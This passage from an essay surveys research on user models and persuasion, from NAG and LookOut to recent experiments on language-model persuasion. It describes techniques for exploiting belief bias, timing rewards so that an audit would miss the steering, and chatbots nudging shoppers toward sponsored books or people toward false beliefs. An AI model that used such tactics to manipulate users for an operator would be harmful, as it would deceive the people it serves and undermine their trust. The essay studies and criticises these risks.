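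Once an argument works in both models, NAG deletes as many steps as it can while keeping both beliefs in range. In an argument that an asteroid hit the Earth 65 million years ago, it dropped the discovery of a giant crater in the Gulf of Mexico because the remaining steps were enough. The normative check covers only the part of the network in the argument, so it can show that a conclusion follows from what the user is told, but not that the user has been told everything relevant.

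Korb, McConachy and Zukerman, in *A Cognitive Model of Argumentation*, describe the three weaknesses in the user model:

- Belief bias is the tendency to overrate evidence for what one already believes and underrate evidence against it.
- Overconfidence makes likely events seem even more likely, and unlikely ones even less likely, than they are.
- The base rate fallacy is the tendency to ignore how common something is to begin with.

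Their example of the third is a well-known problem about a cab in a hit-and-run accident. In a city where 85% of cabs are green and 15% are blue, a witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says the cab was blue. Most people put the probability that it was blue at 80%, but the correct answer is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.17), or 41%, because there are many more green cabs for the witness to mistake for blue ones.

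NAG adds the weaknesses to Bayes' rule as extra multipliers. For a claim H with pieces of evidence N₁ to Nₙ that are independent given H, the user model calculates

O(H|N₁, …, Nₙ) = O(H) × Π (λᵢ × belief biasᵢ × overconfidenceᵢ × base rateᵢ)

O(H) is the odds of the claim, p(H)/(1 − p(H)). Π multiplies together the terms for all the pieces of evidence, and each λᵢ is how many times more likely that piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A weakness has no effect when its multiplier is 1.

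In an invented example, a piece of evidence is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. This evidence should raise a believer's probability from 80% to 89%, but with a belief-bias multiplier of 1.5, the probability rises to 92%. It should raise a doubter's probability from 20% to 33%, but with a multiplier of two thirds, the probability rises only to 25%. NAG can therefore convince the believer with less evidence than it should need, but it needs more than it should to convince the doubter.

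The attitude parameter controls whether NAG may take the easier route. In one of Korb and colleagues' examples, a professor thinks it 80% likely that a job candidate he knows will publish often. She has decent qualifications and previous publications, but her interview went badly. This evidence supports a probability of 70% in the normative model but 90% in the model of the professor, which gives the favourable evidence too much weight and the interview only a fifth of the weight it should have. If the parameter is set to allow this, NAG can use this short argument to make him very confident; otherwise it has to find more evidence.

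Modelling a weakness can also make an argument more thorough. Another professor rejects a candidate after reading only that he studied and worked at weak universities. To raise the professor's estimate of the candidate to 70%, NAG cites the candidate's publications and references. When it models the professor as overconfident, it adds the candidate's ability and book contract. The attitude parameter matters because a program that models someone's bias can use it or try to overcome it.

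McConachy and colleagues report results only for a "normal" attitude, which allows a small departure from correct reasoning. They suggest that a later version might switch each weakness on or off depending on the user's expertise or alertness. A program that combined this with an estimate of attention, like those in the previous section, could identify when someone was easiest to mislead.

NAG's model of these weaknesses was crude, as Korb and colleagues acknowledge. People's errors depend heavily on how a problem is presented. For example, people do take the 85% figure into account when the cab story says that green cabs cause 85% of cab accidents, rather than that they make up 85% of the cabs. NAG's fixed curves would not capture this difference.

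### What NAG did to people's beliefs

In *Bayesian Reasoning in an Abductive Mechanism for Argument Generation and Analysis*, Zukerman, McConachy and Korb (1998) tried the asteroid argument on 32 people over the web. They asked about four beliefs, chose a version of the argument to suit the answers, and then asked again. For example, people who already believed that the climate had suddenly cooled didn't see the argument for that belief. The table shows how many of the people with a wrong belief or no opinion moved to the correct belief, and the size of the shift.

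| Belief | Moved to the correct belief | Shift, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a large asteroid struck 65 million years ago | 58% | 0.50 |
| Whether the climate suddenly cooled at that time | 36% | 0.32 |
| Whether iridium is abundant in the Earth's crust | 83% | 0.84 |
| Whether iridium is abundant in asteroids | 92.5% | 1.81 |

Only the largest shift was statistically significant, and it concerned a fact that NAG had taken from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The clearest success therefore came from giving people well-sourced information. Everyone received an argument chosen to suit them, so the test can't show whether the user model helped.

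A later version of NAG let people question its argument. *Exploratory Interaction with a Bayesian Argumentation System*, by Zukerman, McConachy and colleagues, used a fictional murder in which NAG argued that the suspect, Itchy, was innocent. Users could add or remove a proposition, ask NAG to defend a step, or ask what would follow if a step were less certain. When one user supposed an even chance that Itchy had been outside the victim's window, NAG's conclusion weakened from very probable innocence to possible innocence, so the user could see that the argument depended on that step.

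If this version couldn't make a good case for a claim, it also tried arguing for the opposite, which PRACMA's seller couldn't do. But it could introduce propositions that the user didn't yet believe, and it treated anything the user didn't question as accepted.

Sixteen current and former members of the researchers' department tried it. Their average belief in Itchy's guilt was 41% after the first argument and 36% after they explored it, a difference that wasn't significant. Their confidence in their judgements fell after the first argument and rose overall after they explored it. Neither test compared different settings of the attitude parameter, so NAG provides no evidence about how much a program gains by exploiting people's errors.

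### Selling a house to someone whose preferences are known

Carenini and Moore (2001), in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of User Tailoring on Evaluative Argument*, noticed that researchers had spent years building systems to tailor arguments without testing whether tailoring worked. Their own program, which described houses, used the same kind of weighted sum as PRACMA but got the weights from a questionnaire each user filled in, instead of inferring them from behaviour.

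The program wrote two arguments for the same house. The first, for a user who cares more than twice as much about location as about quality, begins with the safe neighbourhood and describes the quality as good. The second, for a user with different priorities, begins with the quality, which it describes as excellent, and adds that the house is Victorian. Both mention the heavy traffic. The program included drawbacks as well as advantages but left out anything too minor to matter to the user.

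In the experiment, thirty people each explored a set of houses on a computer and listed their four favourites. The program then generated a house that should appeal to that person and presented it as new on the market. Ten people got no argument for the house, ten got an argument based on the weight they gave each feature, and ten got one that treated every feature as equally important. All thirty could see the full details of the house.

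Afterwards they rated the new house and the houses on their list. Carenini and Moore measured how far the new house's rating was above the list's average, in standard deviations. If the list has ratings of 8, 7, 7 and 5 and the new house is one of the 7s, its score is about 0.2. The average score was 0.88 with a tailored argument, and 0.33 and 0.25 in the other two groups. The tailored argument did significantly better than the general argument (p = 0.04) and no argument (p = 0.03). The general argument did not differ significantly from no argument.

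The groups were small, and neither result would remain significant under a strict correction for three comparisons, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.017. The researchers also found no significant differences in people's confidence in their choices or their ratings of the arguments. A tailored argument may therefore make the house more attractive without seeming better written or more convincing to the reader than a general one.

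People given a tailored argument spent an average of 2 minutes 44 seconds looking at houses after the new one appeared, compared with 3 minutes 56 seconds for those given no argument. If the new house really was the best for them, the argument saved them time. If an operator had used the same weights to promote a house it needed to sell, people who searched less could more easily have missed a better one. The experiment can't show whether tailoring would work for such a house, because the program designed every new house to suit the person who saw it.

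### Learning to steer from records of choices

PRACMA's designers had to write down how a buyer thinks, and NAG's designers had to list the mistakes people make. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) describes a program that instead learned both a model of people's choices and a strategy for influencing them.

In their simplest experiment, people repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen, and a smiling or sad face showed whether the choice had earned a reward. Before each choice, a program called the adversary determined whether each square would give a reward. It was designed to make people prefer one square, the target. The researchers required it to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, so that it could not reward only the target.

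The researchers built the adversary in two steps. First they trained a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of what has happened so far, to predict people's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards. The data came from 484 people who had done the task in an earlier study with no adversary trained this way. Training the adversary on real people would have taken far too long, so the researchers froze this network and had the adversary practice against it. The adversary earned a point each time the simulated person chose the target, and learned by reinforcement which reward schedules brought the most points.

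When a new person played, the frozen network used their choices to update its summary of them. The adversary used this summary to decide the next rewards. The network served as a user model that estimated reactions, though its summary was a list of numbers, none labeled as a belief or preference.

The 157 people who played against the adversary chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% in simulations against the practice opponent. The researchers suggest that the people in the new experiment may have differed from those whose choices trained the model.

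Simulations showed how the adversary got around the limit on rewards. It assigned rewards to the target when the person was likely to choose it, and to the other square when the person was unlikely to choose that one. People therefore saw many of the target's rewards and missed many of the other square's. Every face they saw was accurate, and an auditor who counted the rewards would have found 25 for each square. The bias came entirely from the timing of the rewards, which depended on predicting each choice.

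The researchers compared the 70% with an even split, so the result doesn't show how much better the learned model did than a simple handwritten schedule might have. Choosing between two squares for a smiling face is also very different from buying a car. Still, the adversary worked on new people after learning only from simulations, which were based on data from people nobody was trying to steer in this way. Dezfouli and colleagues regard this as a practical advantage, since such data already exist for many tasks.

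The method also worked in a task about holding back a response and in a social exchange game. For the game, the researchers built an adversary to enforce a fair outcome, to show that the method can also serve cooperative ends. The method trains and freezes the model of people before it trains the adversary, so the designer can choose either kind of objective after the model is finished.

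## Why early designers expected the capability to be benign

Microsoft's researchers, like Dezfouli and colleagues, could have used their user models for any aim, but in the Microsoft papers of 1998 and 1999 the aim is always to benefit the user. In the Lumière paper, Horvitz and colleagues say the overall goal is to take automated actions "to optimize the user's expected utility". LookOut, the email and calendar assistant, was meant to act only when acting was worth more to the user than doing nothing.

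### A benevolent assistant and a courteous butler

The LookOut paper by Horvitz sets out twelve principles for mixed-initiative interfaces. The tenth is that an assistant should have "tasteful default behaviors and courtesies that match social expectations for a benevolent assistant". This rule concerns manners, so a program that interrupts politely and leaves when dismissed satisfies it, whatever its purpose. Horvitz takes the assistant's benevolence for granted, and none of the other eleven principles deals with an assistant whose aims differ from the user's.

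Horvitz wanted LookOut to behave like an "intuitive, courteous butler" who occasionally makes a useful suggestion and gets out of the way when the user is too busy to answer. How long the program waited for an answer depended on how likely the user was to want the service, and it waited longer if it heard "hmmm" or "uh". But a program with the same manners could be designed to serve a company's interests instead of the user's, just as a courteous shop assistant works for the shop.

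The paper lists several faults in existing software agents. They guessed badly about what users wanted, gave too little weight to the drawbacks and benefits of acting, and acted at the wrong time. They also gave users too few ways to start a service themselves or correct its results. Better inference and better controls can fix all of these faults. A program that uses accurate guesses and good timing to sell something may have none of them.

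The Lumière study had come closer to the problem when users followed the hidden experts' wrong advice and tried out features they didn't need. Horvitz and colleagues treated this as a harm caused by poor advice, because users concentrated on the wrong problem and lost time. They didn't consider an adviser who might exploit people's readiness to follow advice.

### Why the expectation was reasonable

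Some of the work behind these models came from settings where the user and the organisation supplying the software wanted the same thing. Horvitz and colleagues mention Pathfinder, a diagnostic program that adapted its questions and explanations to the user's expertise in pathology. Vista modelled how flight engineers at NASA's Mission Control would interpret evidence so that it could display the most valuable information, and NASA had nothing to gain from an engineer misreading the display.

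Office was a less perfect case, since Microsoft had things to sell. But Microsoft earned nothing by opening a help window in a spreadsheet program the customer had already bought, and irritating help would probably have made the next version harder to sell.

Researchers also judged user models by how well they helped users. *User Modeling* (Kobsa, 1993) reviews several early trials. In a text editor, help menus that adapted to the user's current error improved performance and reduced mistakes. In a hypertext system, advice based on the user's goal and on earlier users' experience cut search time. Researchers who measure success this way have little reason to build anything that steers people.

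Several sceptics in the field worried instead about whether user models were worth building. In *User Modeling and User Interfaces*, Hollan (1990) argued that designers could get some of the same benefits from models of the task and the subject matter, and from systems that users could tailor themselves. Kobsa cites a 1990 experiment in which people tried to predict which newspaper articles would interest others. The experimenter thought the results cast doubt on whether people, let alone computers, could predict such preferences.

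Sparck Jones (1989), in *Realism about user modelling*, noted a widespread assumption that "the more user model the better". Good's theorem supports this assumption only when the information is free and the program uses the user's own utilities.

### Utilities and thresholds that people set

The early designs also had practical limits that protected users. One was that people wrote the utilities by hand. LookOut learned from experience, but only to estimate what the user wanted and when to offer it. More training could make those estimates better or worse, but it couldn't change which outcomes counted as good, because the designers or the user had set the utilities. A designer who wanted LookOut to favour the company would have had to write that into the table of utilities, where a colleague could find it.

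This protection disappears when a program learns which actions to take from a reward such as clicks or purchases. Nobody then has to write down how bad an unwanted interruption is, and the program may learn to interrupt whenever that increases the reward. Carroll and colleagues conclude that we can't yet rule out systems learning to manipulate people when no designer intended it.

Current systems may also have no utility table to inspect. *A Moment in Time for AI* (Horvitz, 2024) contrasts the clear meaning of systems built on probability and utility with generative models, much of whose detailed operation remains a mystery. Hand-written utilities never guaranteed good intentions, since a company could write a table that favored its own interests, but they made that choice easy to see.

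Users could also set the threshold for acting, with Lumière's "volume control" or LookOut's settings. The user's threshold replaces the one calculated from the utilities. If someone tells LookOut to act only above 90%, it follows that setting even if the operator considers an unwanted calendar harmless.

However, the setting works only if the probability that the program compares with it is accurate. Suppose only a tenth of real emails concern scheduling, but the classifier was trained on equal numbers of scheduling and other emails. Unless it is corrected for the difference, it can rate a message at 90% when the true chance is 50%, and that message would meet a user's 90% setting. An operator could also inflate the probabilities on purpose, and the user would still see the 90% they had chosen.

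Users raise the threshold when a program annoys them, but they have no reason to if they enjoy the steering or don't notice it. For example, the companion's "one more thing" reply kept people talking without significantly increasing their desire to quit. A threshold also controls only whether a program acts, not what it says. A chatbot normally answers every message, so a user who distrusts its recommendations has no threshold to raise.

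### Few actions in a single program

LookOut could do little except open a calendar, draft an appointment or ask whether the user wanted one. Users saw whatever it did and could dismiss the result. In manual mode, it acted only when the user clicked its icon, but it could put a red check mark on the icon whenever it would otherwise have acted. Pointing at the icon showed a summary of the intended action. A user could watch these marks for a week before letting the program act by itself, and a bias toward opening the calendar would have been obvious.

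Seeing every action protects users less when a program chooses between messages. If it can mention any five of twenty true facts about a product, in any order, it can produce about 1.9 million different messages. The buyer can check every word of the one message shown, but can't see the alternatives. PRACMA's car seller made such choices on a small scale, and a language model has far more messages to choose from. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out that AI systems told to change someone's opinion are likely to mix rational and manipulative strategies. A user would have to separate the two within a single reply.

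The models' narrow scope also limited how they could be misused. Lumière/Excel's network covered about 40 problems with one spreadsheet program. It wasn't built to estimate the user's income, loneliness or politics, so it would have been little use for exploiting them. This protection was partial, because a model that detects when someone is lost in a menu can still be used to time an upgrade offer.

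Researchers were already considering user models that served more than one program. Kobsa's 1993 survey describes a "personalization server", proposed in 1991, that would constantly collect information about people's everyday computer work and supply it to other programs on request. Kobsa expected such a server to have only fairly shallow models of its users unless someone also gave it the specialist knowledge each program needed. Language models have removed much of that obstacle. Shaikh and colleagues' general user model, for example, can draw conclusions from almost anything on the screen.

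Shops also had a use for wider models. When Kobsa reviewed the field in *Generic User Modeling Systems* (2001), companies were advertising about 50 tools for personalising websites, though some may not have been available yet. Web personalisation used people's browsing and purchases to target product offers, promotions and banner advertisements. One tool, Frontmind, included Bayesian networks that modelled users' behaviour.

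Most of the tools ran on central servers, so one application could use information another had gathered about a user. A company could add customers' past purchases, demographic data and the groups its marketing researchers had sorted them into. Shops wanted personalisation to start during a newcomer's first short visit, to "bond" the visitor to the shop. The tools often changed what visitors saw based directly on their behaviour, without recording any interest or goal that explained it. A visitor who asked what the shop believed about them might therefore have found little to read or correct.

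These products came onto the market at about the time Horvitz published the LookOut paper. By then, the assumption that a user model would stay inside one program was already failing, first in businesses that had something to sell.

### Kobsa's warning

Kobsa had recognised the danger before the commercial boom. He wrote in the 1993 survey that people had used user modelling "almost exclusively" to make computers more cooperative, but that it could also serve other interests, such as a company's in influencing its customers. His example was a non-cooperative mode of HAM-ANS, the hotel program, that deliberately misled guests about rooms. He had discussed the hazards at more length in 1990, three years before Lumière began. Within two years of the survey, PRACMA's designers had published work on a seller that manipulated buyers' impressions.

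Kobsa wanted users to know that a computer might represent a company, so that they would be as wary of it as of a person trying to influence them. Horvitz's tenth principle works against this, because an assistant with a butler's manners encourages people to trust it as they would a butler. That trust is especially useful to an operator whose aims differ from the users'.

The warning concerns companies that decide to influence their users. Kobsa doesn't raise the possibility that a program might learn from its training to influence users without anyone deciding that it should.

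### What Horvitz wrote later

*Reflections and Framing* (Horvitz, 2014) is a memo that launched a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford. In it, Horvitz asks what happens to democracy and freedom of thought when people can train systems to change others' beliefs and votes, especially "in a stealthy manner". He also asks how to protect people from unwanted inferences about their goals, habits and weaknesses. Under another heading, he proposes that machines should learn about people's weaknesses and biases to help them, for example to focus when they are likely to be distracted. He doesn't point out that one model could be used both to help people and to persuade them.

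In *On the Horizon*, Horvitz (2022) connects the danger to his own research. A program that impersonates someone on a video call has to judge when to speak, and Horvitz cites his earlier joint work on predicting when one speaker will give way to another. A person could also stand by to take over from the program at difficult moments, which Horvitz calls mixed-initiative, the term used for LookOut. He foresees "persuasion toolkits" that would use psychological models to build false but convincing explanations of events. He says they could be used in sales, marketing, political campaigns and legal disputes, and he asks computer scientists to anticipate how others might abuse what they build.

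Many of the paper's proposed defences are against forgery, such as cryptographic records of where a video came from, watermarks, and tests of a caller's identity. None of these would reveal that a company's own assistant had mentioned a true fact to encourage a sale.

*Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) lists ten priorities for AI research and policy. One covers malicious actors who use AI for disinformation and manipulation. Another covers subtle, long-term effects such as overreliance on AI and dependence on AI companions. Neither mentions an ordinary company that profits when its assistant recommends the more expensive product or delays a user who wants to leave.

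### Oversight or a choice left to others

The papers of 1998 and 1999 suggest that the designers overlooked conflicts of interest. They discuss wrong guesses and bad timing in detail but never mention an assistant that serves someone other than its user. The designers could have found this idea in Kobsa's warning or the work on PRACMA. The Lumière paper cites a 1996 survey of user modelling by Jameson, one of PRACMA's designers.

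Horvitz's LookOut paper specifies value "for the user" and lets designers or users set the thresholds. It doesn't treat the operator as a separate party with its own interests, so Horvitz is unlikely to have meant to let the operator choose the utilities. This counts against the more generous interpretation that the designers supplied a method and left that choice to whoever deployed it, although decision theory does take utilities as given.

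In practice, Microsoft had the choice anyway. It shipped the Office Assistant without the user profile or the unprompted offers that the researchers had built into their prototype, and it could have changed the utilities just as freely. The designers' decision about whose interests should count was only an instruction to other designers. Nothing in the software enforced it, and in a program like LookOut, changing one number would have overridden it.

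## How much a user model adds to persuasion by language models

Changing one number in LookOut could make it open a calendar when its users don't want one. An operator could do more harm if the user model also made its program better at changing people's minds. Carenini and Moore's tailored arguments for houses worked better than their general ones, but a language model can write a much better general argument than their program could. The question now is how much more persuasive a language model becomes when it also has information about the person it is talking to.

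Measuring how much a user model adds to persuasion requires comparing the same language model with and without information about the person. Some encouraging results come from other comparisons. For example, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) cites an experiment in which personalised conversations with a chatbot raised charitable donations. The comparison group had talked with the chatbot about something unrelated, so an appeal that wasn't personalised might have worked just as well.

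### Tailored messages

The first tests used single messages. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write advertisements, political appeals and health messages to match people's personality traits, political orientation or moral values. Across four studies, the matched messages changed attitudes and intentions. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) cites a similar result for political advertisements matched to personality, though the effects on individuals were small. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested political microtargeting with language models, and Caffier and colleagues list that work among the studies that found no benefit.

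Caffier and colleagues' own experiments show how both results can occur. GPT-4.5 and human writers wrote short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities. Some posts were general, and others were each tailored to one of 24 kinds of reader, defined by age group, gender, political leaning and religiosity. Each participant saw six posts, including some tailored to a different kind of reader than the participant, and divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves.

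In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored posts raised no more than general ones. In the second, with 642 people, tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus and general posts 11.1%, a statistically significant but small difference (0.12 standard deviations). The difference is also weak evidence about language models, because it averages over posts by people and by GPT-4.5, and the researchers reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first experiment. Only the human posts were new, and this time people wrote the tailored ones for readers like themselves.

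Readers in the second experiment rated GPT-4.5's general posts 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness, its correctly tailored posts 4.93, and its posts tailored to the wrong kind of reader 4.55. On this measure, tailoring didn't help even when it was correct, and it lowered the rating by about 0.4 points when it was wrong. An operator with an unreliable user model might therefore do better to ignore it.

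### Debates with GPT-4

The most cited evidence for personalisation is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). Participants debated a topic online against another person or GPT-4, with an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. Some opponents received the participant's answers to a demographic survey. The 2024 preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, describes 820 participants, including 150 who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal data and 150 who debated it when it did not.

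The table shows how each kind of opponent changed the odds that participants would agree more with the opposing side, compared with a human opponent who had no personal data. The 95% confidence interval is roughly the range of effects that fits the results.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
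| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The 81.2% figure combines the effect of the personal data with any difference between GPT-4 and a human debater. Comparing the two GPT-4 groups isolates the effect of the data. The original paper reported a significant difference between these groups (p = 0.04), but that was a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reports that personal data raised the odds by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (p = 0.07). The experiment was too small to distinguish a large benefit from none.

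A month after the correction, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) repeated the mistake by citing the 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data. It also described a consensus that personalisation plays a decisive role.

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes work by Lin and colleagues on political persuasion. In three experiments, every chatbot personalised its answers, and an analysis of the conversations ranked personalisation as the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment added a control group that got unpersonalised answers, and it found no significant difference between the groups.

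### Seventy-seven thousand people

The largest test is by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three studies, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them toward a chosen position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

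The researchers tried three ways of using personal data:

- In the prompt, they gave the model the person's initial rating and written explanation of their view.
- In fine-tuning, they trained models on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with that information and nine further details, such as age, ideology, party and trust in AI.
- With a reward model, a second model used the same data to predict which of 12 or 20 candidate replies would persuade the person most.

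On average, personal data added 0.43 points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. None of the methods added more than 1 point. Other changes mattered more:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Adding personal data | 0.43 |
| Training a model with ten times as much computation | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.94 (GPT-4o), 3.60 (GPT-4.5) |
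| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

Personal data increased persuasion, since the interval excludes zero, but the gain was about a twentieth of the 9.4 points by which the average conversation moved people. Across the different prompts, each additional factual claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion, so the gain from personal data was about the same as the difference associated with one or two more claims.

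These results make it unlikely that earlier tests failed only because they put personal data in a prompt instead of training on it. But the reward model chose among replies that all followed the same persuasion strategy, so it couldn't switch from statistics to stories for someone who responds better to stories. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that a reward model that could choose between strategies would persuade better.

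### Why a good general argument leaves little to add

Good's theorem suggests one reason for the small gain. Information about a person helps a persuader only if it changes what the persuader would say. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all readers care most about cost and half about fairness. An argument about a reader's main concern moves them 12 points, and the other argument moves them 6. A persuader who can make only one argument and knows nothing about the reader moves them 9 points on average. Knowing each reader's main concern raises the average to 12, and guessing it correctly 70% of the time raises it to 10.2.

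If the persuader instead uses both arguments, and each reader responds only to the stronger one, everyone moves 12 points and a user model adds nothing.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with elite debaters, including four world champions, who had researched the issues and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems, prompted to supply information, shifted people's views 4.6 points further than the debaters did and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 claims per conversation and did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

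One explanation the researchers offer is that a person who hears more claims is more likely to hear the argument they are most open to. Making many claims would then provide much of the benefit of a user model. The researchers can't rule out other explanations, such as that people take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

Approaches that depend on understanding the listener also did poorly. In the 2025 experiments, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's views before arguing were both less effective than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. In the contest with human experts, the human persuaders said that most of their conversations relied more on stories, the partner's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts.

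A model that gives people many relevant claims already beats the best human persuaders tested, and the largest experiment found that personal data added almost nothing. These results are the strongest case that personalisation adds little. But an operator can still mislead users with false claims without knowing anything about the users. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information cut the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. In the contest with human experts, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people were poor at telling which persuaders were making things up.

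Most of the effect fades within months. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the contest, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 at a follow-up five to ten months later.

### Learning from replies

The 0.43 points measure what personal data adds to a conversation, which already provides information about the user. Someone who objects that a policy will hurt small businesses has told the model what they care about. As the earlier work on attribute inference showed, the model may also infer their age or education from how they write. A chatbot without personal data therefore still has a user model, though one that starts empty.

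*The Manipulation Problem* (Rosenberg, 2023) describes this as a feedback loop like a thermostat's. The program tries to influence the person, senses the reaction, adjusts its tactics and tries again. The operator's aim takes the place of the target temperature. The paper gives no data, but PRACMA's car seller already worked in much this way.

The roughly 3-point advantage of conversations over static messages probably overstates the effect of this adaptation, since a conversation of about seven turns also contains more facts than a 200-word message and holds people's attention longer. The experiments didn't include a control conversation in which the model ignored people's replies.

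A model can also adapt to reactions that people don't put into words. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset while GPT-4 Turbo argued against their opinions. In half the conversations, the model received their heart rate and pupil size. Those conversations moved people 0.57 points further on a seven-point scale, with an interval from 0.06 to 1.07. People moved toward the chatbot's view in 25 of 47 conversations with sensor data and 12 of 46 without.

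The sensor data may not have caused this. Only the conversations with sensor data included instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. In those conversations, the model asked questions in 68% of its replies, compared with 92% in the others, so it may have been more persuasive because it sounded more certain. The researchers could have tested whether the person's own data mattered by giving the model the same instructions with another person's heart rate.

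Answering people's own reasons can also benefit them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had a language model talk with 2,190 people who believed conspiracy theories and respond to what each person said. Caffier and colleagues report that belief fell by about 20% and the effect lasted two months. If someone believes a theory because of one supposed anomaly, a general rebuttal may not address it, so a user model that includes the person's reasons seems to matter more here than a demographic label would.

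Even so, this experiment doesn't show how much the personalisation contributed because, as Yazan and colleagues point out, every conversation meant to reduce belief was personalised. A well-informed general rebuttal might have done nearly as well, given how much facts mattered in the other experiments. The method can also be used to promote false beliefs, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite work in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

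### Purchases and other actions

Most of these experiments measured political opinions, and demographic data may be especially weak evidence of what will change those. Knowing that someone is 45 and employed helps little in predicting which argument for a carbon tax will move them. Recommending a book is different, because a good recommendation has to match the reader's tastes.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When a chatbot only listed sponsored books first, 26.8% of people chose one. When the researchers told it to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did. Participants in both groups were about equally likely to keep their book instead of taking a dollar, so those who had been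 steered seemed to value their choice as much as the others did.

The chatbot had no stored profile of the shoppers, but they told it what they wanted to read. When trying to persuade, it personalised its descriptions of sponsored books much more often than those of other books. More of this pattern in a conversation was associated with an estimated 11.8-percentage-point increase in the person's chance of choosing a sponsored book (interval 3.8 to 19.8). Adding caveats to other books and describing them flatly had stronger associations, with increases of 20.9 and 18.9 points respectively.

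These results are correlations, because the chatbot chose its own tactics. Shoppers who talked at length about their tastes gave it more information, but may also have been more open to suggestions. The study therefore shows that a chatbot can steer purchases using what people say in one conversation, but not how much of the effect depends on what it learns about them.

Results about attitudes may not apply to actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask 14,779 people to sign real petitions and donate to the organisations behind them. In the second of two studies, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the models and prompts that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close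 to zero in both studies.

The prompt that relied on facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst of eight at getting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. The prompt that gained the most signatures, at 23.7 points, let the model choose among all the techniques as the conversation went on. Adapting in this way may therefore be more useful for getting people to act than for changing their opinions, though this prompt beat the next best by only 2.5 points. The researchers didn't vary personal data, so the study doesn't show how a stored user model would affect people's actions.

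Yazan and colleagues tested how a much weaker kind of tailoring affected both an attitude and a decision. They told 407 people about a fictional city whose experts recommended setting money aside for the risks of a flood barrier. GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts were exaggerating. Some participants got the arguments with analogies from their own job, studies or hobbies.

When the assistant's tone was neutral, these analogies made it less persuasive. People's confidence in the experts fell by about 7 points less, on a 100-point scale, than it did with the plain version. When the assistant was also warm, with praise and emojis, the analogies did not make it less persuasive, but the combination was no more persuasive than the plain version. Neither the analogies nor the warmth detectably affected decisions. In every group, more than half of the people who had approved the experts' budget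 rejected it after talking to the assistant.

The analogies added about 21 words to each answer but no information about the flood barrier, which may have diluted the argument. PRACMA and the program by Carenini and Moore used their user models to choose which facts to mention. Yazan and colleagues kept the arguments the same for everyone, so their result is evidence against adding personalised analogies but doesn't test choosing facts to suit the person.

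### Were the user models too thin?

The main reply to the case against personalisation is that researchers have mostly tested user models containing little information about the person: a few demographic labels, a job title, or a paragraph about one political issue. According to Yazan and colleagues, Teeny and Matz argue that tailoring to a trait should work only if the trait matters to the person, and recommend using deeper characteristics, such as personality and moral values. A commercial assistant may have months of conversations to draw on, and a general user model like the one by Shaikh and colleagues can add information from whatever appears on the user's screen.

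The best test of richer data so far gives this reply little support. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had a summary of each person's intake survey, which covered personality, life events, habits and hobbies and took a median of 26 minutes. Another group's chatbot remembered the earlier conversations, and a third group's had no personal information.

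People noticed the personalisation, but it didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot. After the first day, both personalised groups were less willing to take its advice than the control group, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. The group whose chatbot had a survey summary later closed about half of this gap. The other group's chatbot personalised from memories, and it had none on the first day, so something in the instructions to personalise must have caused the reluctance, rather than knowledge of the user.

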